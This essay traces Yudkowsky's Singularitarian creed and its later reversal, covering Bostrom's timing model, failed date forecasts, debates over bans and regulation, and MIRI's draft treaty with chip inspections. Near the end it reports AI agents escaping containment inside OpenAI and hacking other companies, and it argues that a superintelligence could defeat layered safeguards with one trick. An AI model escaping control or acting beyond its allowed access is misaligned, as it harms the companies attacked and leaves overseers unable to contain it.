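Bostrom found no such simple rule for people who care mainly about those who already exist. They have to weigh the danger of dying of old age against that of a catastrophe. Yudkowsky described the same choice when he said he wanted his four living grandparents to reach Apotheosis.

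Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) analysed this choice in detail and argued against several people, including Yudkowsky, who by then wanted a global ban. Bostrom compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody, launching it at once gives an average life expectancy of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years people would have without it as long as x is below about 97 per cent.

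The result is less extreme when people can also wait. Assuming that safety research gradually lowers the risk, Bostrom found that the best delay was usually less than ten years. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of safety progress, because people need not wait long if progress is very fast and gain little by waiting if it is very slow. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. This is more cautious than "as fast as possible", even though Bostrom left out future generations, whose interests had decided the matter in 2003. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that a full answer would have to take other factors into account. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, called the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

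All these calculations assume that waiting makes the Singularity safer. Yudkowsky thought waiting made a nanotechnology war more likely. If he was right, concern for future generations is also a reason to hurry. So his case depends much less on the 55 million deaths than on which technology would come first.

### The predicted dates

Yudkowsky and Worley put dates on the Singularity several times:

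| Written | Source | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Yudkowsky | AI most realistically in 2020, at the earliest 2006; nanotechnology war before 2015, at the earliest 2003 |
| 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* | Target of 2010, preferably 2005 |
| January 2001 | Yudkowsky | 2008, with a range up to 2020 |
| October 2001 | Yudkowsky | Most likely 2008–2010, with less than 5 per cent at 2005 and at 2020 |
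| 2000 or later | Worley | Before about 2030, with the earliest forecasts at 2005–2010 |

The dates in the plan are deadlines for beating nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky said they were not the most likely dates. He needed a deadline because in March 1999 he realistically expected the war at least five years before the AI. In January 2001 he said he had moved his forecast for AI from 2025 to 2008. Worley added that if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it. He also said that by 2040 at the latest, people should be able to find an AI by brute force, trying programs until one worked.

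In October 2000, Andrew Lias warned the Extropians that AI researchers had "repeatedly embarrassed" themselves with overconfident forecasts. He thought the Singularity might come by 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow, and that nobody knew enough to say. The idea of the Singularity frightened him, and he would probably have lobbied to stop it, or to delay it safely, if he had thought either was possible.

A year later Yudkowsky argued that fear of embarrassment was a poor basis for strategy, because it led people to plan for 2040 when, by his estimate, 90% of the probability lay between 2005 and 2020. Without an organised effort, he would extend the range to 2025. He called a forecast of 2050 "absurd", barring a nuclear war or a violent revolt against machines. "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong", he wrote. He was honest to say so in public, but being willing to look foolish does not make an estimate more accurate,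 and his was the kind of confidence Lias had warned about. By the end of 2020, neither a Singularity nor a nanotechnology war had occurred.

### The "Shiva-Singularity"

Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky also considered what to do if people knew for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He wrote that this "Shiva-Singularity", which he named after the Hindu god of destruction, might still be a goal for all of humanity to share. He found dying in the creation of something better "significantly less pointless" than dying of old age or in a nanowar. He far preferred Apotheosis, but he thought that sometimes even the best available action is not a good one.

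The comparison with old age fails because old age kills individuals and leaves their children alive. The passage also undermines his case for speed. If a superintelligence is going to kill everyone, people who die of old age before it arrives have not missed a rescue. Delay then harms nobody and gives everybody more years to live. The two deaths would be comparable only if a nanowar were unavoidable, and even then people would have to agree that the thing replacing them was better.

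Jim Fehlinger complained about this attitude on the Extropians list on 16 January 2001. According to him, Yudkowsky had often said that humanity's fate did not matter once it had created a superintelligence. Fehlinger had seen the inventor Ray Kurzweil show a graph on which the Great Depression was a small dip in economic growth, and he imagined a similar graph, drawn after machines had replaced people, on which human extinction was a dip too small to notice. He wrote that many people would think anyone who could contemplate this calmly "must be a bit of a monster", and that they would never trust the Singularitarians.

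Hal Finney, another Extropian, replied that it did not matter much whether our descendants were "meat or metal". Dale Johnstone defended Yudkowsky differently, saying that Yudkowsky must have meant human-ness, the qualities that make people human, when he wrote "humanity", and that he did care about the people now alive. Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone for putting it perfectly. He said that ever since he first heard the word "Singularity" he had wanted to stop the 150,000 deaths a day, seen no conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity, and thought that people should drop any part of human-ness that turned out to be a bad idea. He had changed his mind about other things, and now thought that individuals would be able to opt out and that making a superintelligence friendly might take extra work.

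Fehlinger's summary was too harsh, given how much Yudkowsky talked about preventing deaths, but Fehlinger had not made up the attitude. In March 1999 Yudkowsky had told den Otter that with so little time left he was not "being picky about what kind of Singularity" he would accept. Yudkowsky revised the creed three months after Fehlinger complained, and the revised version still includes the Shiva-Singularity, a complete conflict of interest between humanity and a superintelligence.

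### Nonsuppression

If nanotechnology was about to destroy the world, the obvious response was to slow it down. Yudkowsky opposed this, and Nonsuppression is the rule against trying to stop other people from developing a technology. He gave four grounds:

- Bans in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists.
- For every person who wants AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably another who wants nanotechnology and fears AI. If they sabotage each other, less far-sighted organisations will take over.
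- Fear of technology spreads. A law against nanotechnology would soon lead to laws against AI and brain modification.
- Nobody understands the future well enough to know what to stop. AI might turn out to need hardware that only nanotechnology can provide.

He described the sabotage as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking the other but both lose if both attack. The payoffs are different for someone who expects nanotechnology to kill everyone. If mutual sabotage stopped both technologies, he would lose his AI but stay alive. He should prefer a truce only if sabotage cannot stop nanotechnology or if AI is likely to arrive first, so this argument for a truce depends on the claim that suppression fails.

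The appeal to humility conflicts with Yudkowsky's goal of creating a superintelligence as fast as possible, because a person who knows too little to stop a technology also knows too little to speed one up.

Yudkowsky made an exception for limits on proliferation. He favored stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but thought that refusing to develop them could have handed victory to Hitler or Stalin. But for a country without the bomb, a limit on proliferation is a ban on development, so the exception lets those who already have a technology keep it from everyone else.

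Three months after the creed came out, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for suppression in Wired (2000). He wanted humanity to relinquish the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He thought defensive shields against these technologies would be as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He also thought nobody should pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction, which is a direct objection to Apotheosis.

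Joy cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. They were hard to create but would be easy to copy once they existed, so the United States was safer without them. He knew that his proposal would be harder to enforce, because the new technologies had many commercial uses and, unlike uranium, ideas can be copied freely. Enforcement would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets, and scientists brave enough to report violations.

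In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of "we", arguing that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. Even if most countries banned it, computers would keep improving until countries outside the ban could build an AI, then small groups, then one person in a basement. He asked anyone who proposed halting the progress of computers to get rid of all nuclear weapons first, as a test. He also thought a failed ban would do harm by making AI research secret and stopping the spread of Friendly AI theory. He recommended "selective support", which means choosing the technology one wants to arrive first and helping it along. This does some good even if only a few people do it, whereas a ban does nothing without political power.

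Biological weapons are a mixed precedent for Joy. Most countries have kept to the 1972 convention against them, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge weapons program. The world survived that violation because nobody used the weapons. A self-improving AI could be dangerous as soon as someone built it, so a ban on it would have to work much better than the convention did, or at least hold long enough for safety research to catch up.

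Yudkowsky was against regulation too. He expected Congress or a review board to demand unbreakable rules of obedience, which sound safe but which he thought would not work. He preferred to trust the leading projects, because the best researchers would run them and were the most likely to solve the problem of Friendly AI. His own account of computing power weakens this argument, because if building an AI eventually takes much less understanding than making it friendly, the leading projects may no longer be run by people who understand the danger.

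In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard gave a different reason to distrust the leading projects. He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and give them goals such as profit and military power, whatever the researchers wanted. He thought only a strong public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

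Yudkowsky replied for the Singularity Institute the next day. He thought the danger was that people would destroy the world by accident. He argued that anyone who understood AI well enough to choose its goals could give it fair ones, while anyone who understood less would not get what they asked for. People fighting over the AI's values were therefore only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". This argument assumes that a person with that much skill would also want to be fair, which Hibbard had no reason to accept.

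Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard proposed that any machine that could learn and do more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second must have human happiness as its only initial goal. Experts would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Powerful chips would detect when someone was using them in large clusters and stop working without an inspection certificate, and treaties would set up an international body like the one that inspects nuclear programs. In a looser version, private projects could get licences and would have inspectors on their design teams.

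The parts about chips and inspections are specific enough to meet the challenge. The required goal is much worse, because a machine that learns to value the signs of happiness may produce smiles and cheerful voices in people who are not happy. The goal is a good example of the plausible but unworkable rule Yudkowsky feared, although a government could adopt the inspections without it.

Yudkowsky answered that democracy has no "divine right" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard called this contempt for ordinary people and said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. Hibbard reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought much of the disagreement was about how quickly the Singularity would develop. If AI improves over many years under many owners, an agency can learn from its mistakes, and it matters a great deal who the owners are.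 If the first AI to improve itself becomes a superintelligence within days, the inspectors, like the programmers Yudkowsky preferred to trust, have to be right before it starts.

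## What Yudkowsky and the rationalist movement later rejected and kept

Yudkowsky later told readers of his homepage to assume that "anything from 2001 or earlier was written by a different person" with the same name. He last revised the creed in April 2001, so he disowned all of it, but he kept parts of it in practice. By the end of 2002 he had given up the belief that a superintelligence would be good by nature, and with it the case for speed. He continued to oppose bans for at least another six years, and he still holds much of what he put into the definition of a Singularitarian.

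### The belief that a superintelligence would be good

In 1997 Yudkowsky thought he could show that building a superintelligence was right without knowing what "right" meant. He reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a group of autobiographical essays from 2008. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth 0, so that possibility cannot affect which action people should choose. They may as well assume that life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed to find it for 2,500 years, so people should build something clever enough to find it. On this view, anyone who warned that the machine would wipe out humanity had to mean either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right or wrong, including building the machine.

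By 2008 Yudkowsky said he couldn't even count the flaws in the argument. The zero was arbitrary, since the second term also drops out if every outcome is worth 100. A worse mistake was to assume that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. If a machine ranks every possible action from best to worst and takes the best, changing one line of its program could make it take the worst without changing what it knows about morality.

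A much smaller problem first bothered him in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls wondering whether some people would want an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute, probably would. Such people would have a reason to support a rival project, and Yudkowsky found the idea of fighting over the Singularity unbearable. He therefore began working out a fallback morality that programmers could write into the AI in case pure logic gave it no goals. He meant it to cover an unlikely case, but it made him think for the first time about how to put a goal into a machine.

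Yudkowsky's writing from 2001 shows him partway through the change. In his January message about which of his views had changed and which hadn't, he said he had moved his "default assumption" from objective morality to Friendly AI. That April, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he treated benevolence as something to design. Yet in the creed, which he revised a day later, he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, and doubted only whether its ethics would look like kindness and love.

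He remembers this a little differently in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, where he says that in 2001 he considered Friendly AI a mere contingency plan. In both accounts, he had stopped treating a good outcome as automatic. The message is better evidence of what he thought at the time, because by 2008 he found his old writing too painful to reread and did not trust his own reconstruction of it.

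Yudkowsky kept his high opinion of intelligence. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he still calls it "the lever that lifts worlds", though he no longer assumes a superintelligence could find a way around the speed of light.

### The same plan with a different reason

Yudkowsky's father used to say that under the present system the government would have outlawed automobiles to protect the saddle industry, a joke that also appears in the creed under Nonsuppression. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky describes growing up with the clear idea that scientists and engineers were the good side and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and anesthetics in childbirth were the bad side. Anyone who said technology had risks as well as benefits sounded to him like someone on the bad side, or someone looking for easy applause.

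Yudkowsky's first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Other technophiles thought defense would be easy and talked about unassailable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that nobody could even secure computer networks. During the argument he realized that humanity might die out. He concluded that he had missed this because he was too attached to the benefits he expected, but he did not reconsider the plans he had made in that state of mind. He still planned to build AI as fast as possible, but now because he thought it had to arrive before nanotechnology.

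If a nanotechnology war was close, that was a good reason to hurry, whatever his motives. But this confession helps explain why he held nanotechnology and AI to such different standards. A self-improving AI is also a computer program, so his remark about insecure networks should have worried him about AI too.

He did much the same thing in 2001. After admitting that AI could be dangerous, he gave up the open-source project but went over his old arguments against bans and still planned to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he stopped in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and saw that if they had done anything at all, they would have killed people. He resolved not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe", and to tell others that he wasn't ready to write code, which lowered his status among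 AI researchers.

The principle of Solidarity was based on choosing the best available action, even if it was not a good one. Yudkowsky later thought that even the best project in the world could kill everyone, so being better than the alternatives was no longer enough.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on the essay. He expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a project that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in building AI sooner without knowing that the outcome will be good. That is a good reason for a careful project not to rush, but it doesn't stop careless projects from rushing. If Legg was right about the timing, anyone who wanted safe AI had to find a much faster way to develop the theory of friendliness or stop everyone from building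 powerful AI.

### From Nonsuppression to a treaty

In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought that the technophiles' warnings about regulation were "more or less correct" and doubted that a government could do anything sensible about Friendly AI, but he had also lost his faith in science and private industry. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him saying that civilization was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it".

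Ten years later, in March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, where he demanded an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to be willing to bomb a rogue data center and to run some risk of nuclear war. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

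Two months after the book, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft is an answer to Yudkowsky's old argument that bans in democracies would leave a technology to rogue states and terrorists. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first, so the ban would not begin with democracies alone. Inspectors would concentrate on hardware, because NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML sells, so a terrorist who can copy a program still cannot make the chips.

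Anyone with computing power equivalent to more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware to a monitored facility. Training runs of more than 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs of more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. If anyone tried to build a superintelligence, including a country outside the treaty, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes.

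Someone cheating with a hidden cluster of 16 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. That is a long time for a system well below the frontier in 2025, when about 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵. But a method that needed a tenth as much computing would cut the five years to six months. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient chips and training methods. This restriction responds to Yudkowsky's warning in 2001 that progress would eventually let one person build an AI in a basement, but it is the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas.

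Much of this resembles the scheme of chip controls and international inspections that Hibbard offered Yudkowsky in 2003. It also extends an exception already in the creed, where Yudkowsky supported limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. Unlike the nuclear treaty, which lets five countries keep their bombs, MIRI's draft doesn't let anyone have a superintelligence. MIRI opposes even a single project under international control. MIRI (2025) wrote that by far the most likely result of such a project "is that we all die".

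Critics objected most to the strikes. A review in the Spectator, *The end is nigh*, said that the plan could itself start a nuclear war, and mocked the idea that China would not mind an American attack on North Korea. The draft gives China a seat on the council that reviews strikes, but the council's decisions must be unanimous, so a country that carried out a strike could presumably block a finding against itself.

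Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum responded to the TIME article by citing Israel's bombings of nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. Another reader pointed out that neither country had nuclear weapons, so the examples provide little evidence about attacking a country that has them.

A third reader called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 20 per cent. But that depends on how much the plan reduces the risk. If a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and the treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent, the treaty would prevent more expected deaths than it causes as long as it raises the risk of war by less than 20 percentage points. The better objection is that nobody knows whether the treaty would cut the risk of extinction that much.

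The argument about rogue states still has powerful supporters. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a pause is infeasible and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland wants to pause at once and negotiate with China, partly because he thinks safety needs many years and America's lead is much shorter. But if China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. He accepts the old argument as a fallback, whereas MIRI expects the winner of such a race to die with everyone else.

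### More and the cost of delay

In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, all veterans of the Extropians list. More argued that aging is killing everyone alive and that advanced AI could help, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author sides with him. Yudkowsky had once made the same argument himself.

Yudkowsky can care about those deaths and still reject the conclusion. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching a superintelligence at once is the better choice only if the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent, and Yudkowsky seems to think the risk of building one with present methods is at least that high. He and More therefore disagree mainly about the danger rather than the value of the lives.

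The other speakers preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for near-perfect safety. If five layers each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all five fail only once in 100,000 times. But if a single trick defeats every layer, five layers are no better than one, and a superintelligence would be good at finding such tricks. Yudkowsky said he would consider his treaty a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it led to a conventional war.

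His most recent evidence comes from existing AI systems. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI in May and begun hacking other companies by July. These incidents show that a leading company could not contain its own systems, which is a large part of what the book warned about, but they are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

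Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Yudkowsky's record of predicting dates is poor. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cited his old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though the reviewer fairly added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

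### What Yudkowsky kept

Yudkowsky kept the principle of activism almost unchanged, except that he now works to prevent the Singularity instead of bringing it about. The anniversary post announces a giveaway of 1,000 copies of the book and asks for "all hands on deck". He also still treats the Singularity as a natural event with physical causes. In the creed he said that people should work for it because it was not destined to happen, and a treaty against it makes sense for the same reason.

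He also kept Globalism's idea of a shared fate. In TIME he wrote that "we all live or die as one" and called this a fact of nature. But he no longer thinks that being willing to share everyone's fate gives a person the right to choose that fate. He protested that the dead would include "children who did not choose this", an objection that also applies to the Shiva-Singularity he once defended.

Independence fits poorly with his new position, because the treaty's inspectors would be looking for people like the Singularitarian who carries on alone after all the others have died in a trucking accident.

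The hope of Apotheosis also seems to have survived, though as a more distant prospect. MIRI's treaty is against the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and the delay is meant partly to allow research into how to design superhuman minds safely. Yudkowsky has also long been interested in another route, human intelligence enhancement. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research organisations pursue it, and offered them his ideas if somebody would spend at least $100 million a year. Greater-than-human intelligence reached this way would still be a Singularity under his own definition.

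### LessWrong and the Institute's new name

In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning became the core of a new community site, LessWrong. He had written the creed partly "to shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme", but on LessWrong he tried to teach people how to check a belief before they joined a cause. The site's first rules included a request not to mention the Singularity or artificial general intelligence (AGI) until the end of April 2009, so that those topics would not take over. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he says he wrote the essays partly "to leave a trail to where I ended up by accident", so that others would need less luck. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, which collects the autobiographical essays, presents his own history as an example of irrational belief.

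In the essays, Yudkowsky also warned about movements like the one he had tried to start. In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* (2007), he argued that any group with a cause will drift towards cultishness unless its members keep resisting. In the creed, he had relied on an appreciation of intelligence to keep Singularitarians from fanaticism. His own case had shown him that this was not enough, because he had used his intelligence to find flaws in other people's positions and had examined his own much less closely.

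People still looked to Yudkowsky despite the warnings. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their AI work will destroy the world, wrote that the AI safety community has no single unifying argument but does have "a central figure: Eliezer Yudkowsky".

Its members disagree with him, though. Alexander says in *Against SURA* (2026) that until about 2023 most of them thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for careful companies to use a short lead over competitors to do safety research. After ChatGPT, a pause looked more achievable and they put more effort into it. Alexander supports a pause but objects to people who want careful companies to stop on their own with no plan for what happens if the race continues. A few members still argue for speed. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy changed the book's title to "if no one builds it,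 everyone dies" and warned that a pause could end the investment boom that funds AI. This resembles the argument under Solidarity, but without the nanotechnology war.

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, mainly to end brand confusion. It had just sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a company co-founded by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and had agreed to change its name. The institute was not admitting error by dropping the word "Singularity", which had clearly become more useful to other people.

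### The other Singularitarians

Kurzweil had done more than anyone to popularize the word "Singularitarian". His *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines a Singularitarian, in a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", as someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. This definition leaves out the activism that Yudkowsky had added when he redefined the term. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, other people used the term for anyone who predicts a Singularity, which is nearly the old meaning, and Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

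The futurist David Wood, in *The Singularitarian Stance*, says he has the word "singularitarian" on his business card. For him it means a set of views about AGI. Although he uses the same name, his own principles, set out in *The principles in depth*, differ noticeably from Yudkowsky's creed. They are recommendations for managing risky technology, with chapters on responsible development and enforcement.

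Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been the institute's director of research, remained optimistic. In 2010 he attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI without a proof of safety would almost certainly end humanity. He said that nobody had given a convincing argument for this, and he preferred to learn about safety by building early systems. In *Why "everyone dies" gets AGI all wrong* (2025) he argued that compassion tends to come with intelligence, citing the social life of mammals. This is a milder form of the belief Yudkowsky had given up. But mammals became social because they raised young and lived in groups, and an AI has no such history. One reader also objected that even compassionate people often behave badly in a corporation or an army.

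### The claim that it is all one ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) think these disputes hide a deeper agreement. They put Singularitarianism in a family of seven ideologies that they call TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the family to twentieth-century eugenics and hold it responsible for the race to build AGI. They want engineers to build limited-purpose systems that people can test properly.

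Gebru and Torres are right about where Singularitarianism came from. Yudkowsky wrote in the creed that it grew out of "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", and he has argued with the same Extropians for almost 30 years. The link to eugenics is weaker in his case. As a teenager he wrote that the strong exist to serve the weak and can do so only "by making others equally strong", which is very different from deciding who should have children. However, he did think of low intelligence as a defect to fix, and Gebru and Torres could fairly cite that.

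James Hughes had once called the Singularity a "techno-Rapture", but in 2023 he and Eli Sennesh argued against an earlier version of the charge. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored left-wing futurists. Ozy Brennan (2024) objected in the magazine Asterisk to treating the seven as a single bundle.

The debate of January 2026 supports that objection. Vita-More told the other speakers, "We've known each other for decades," and "We're not aligned." Gebru and Torres can reply that everyone in the debate took the possibility of superintelligence seriously. But More wants people to build it, and Yudkowsky wants governments to be ready to bomb data centers where people try, so nobody can predict which policy either man will support from his membership in the family.
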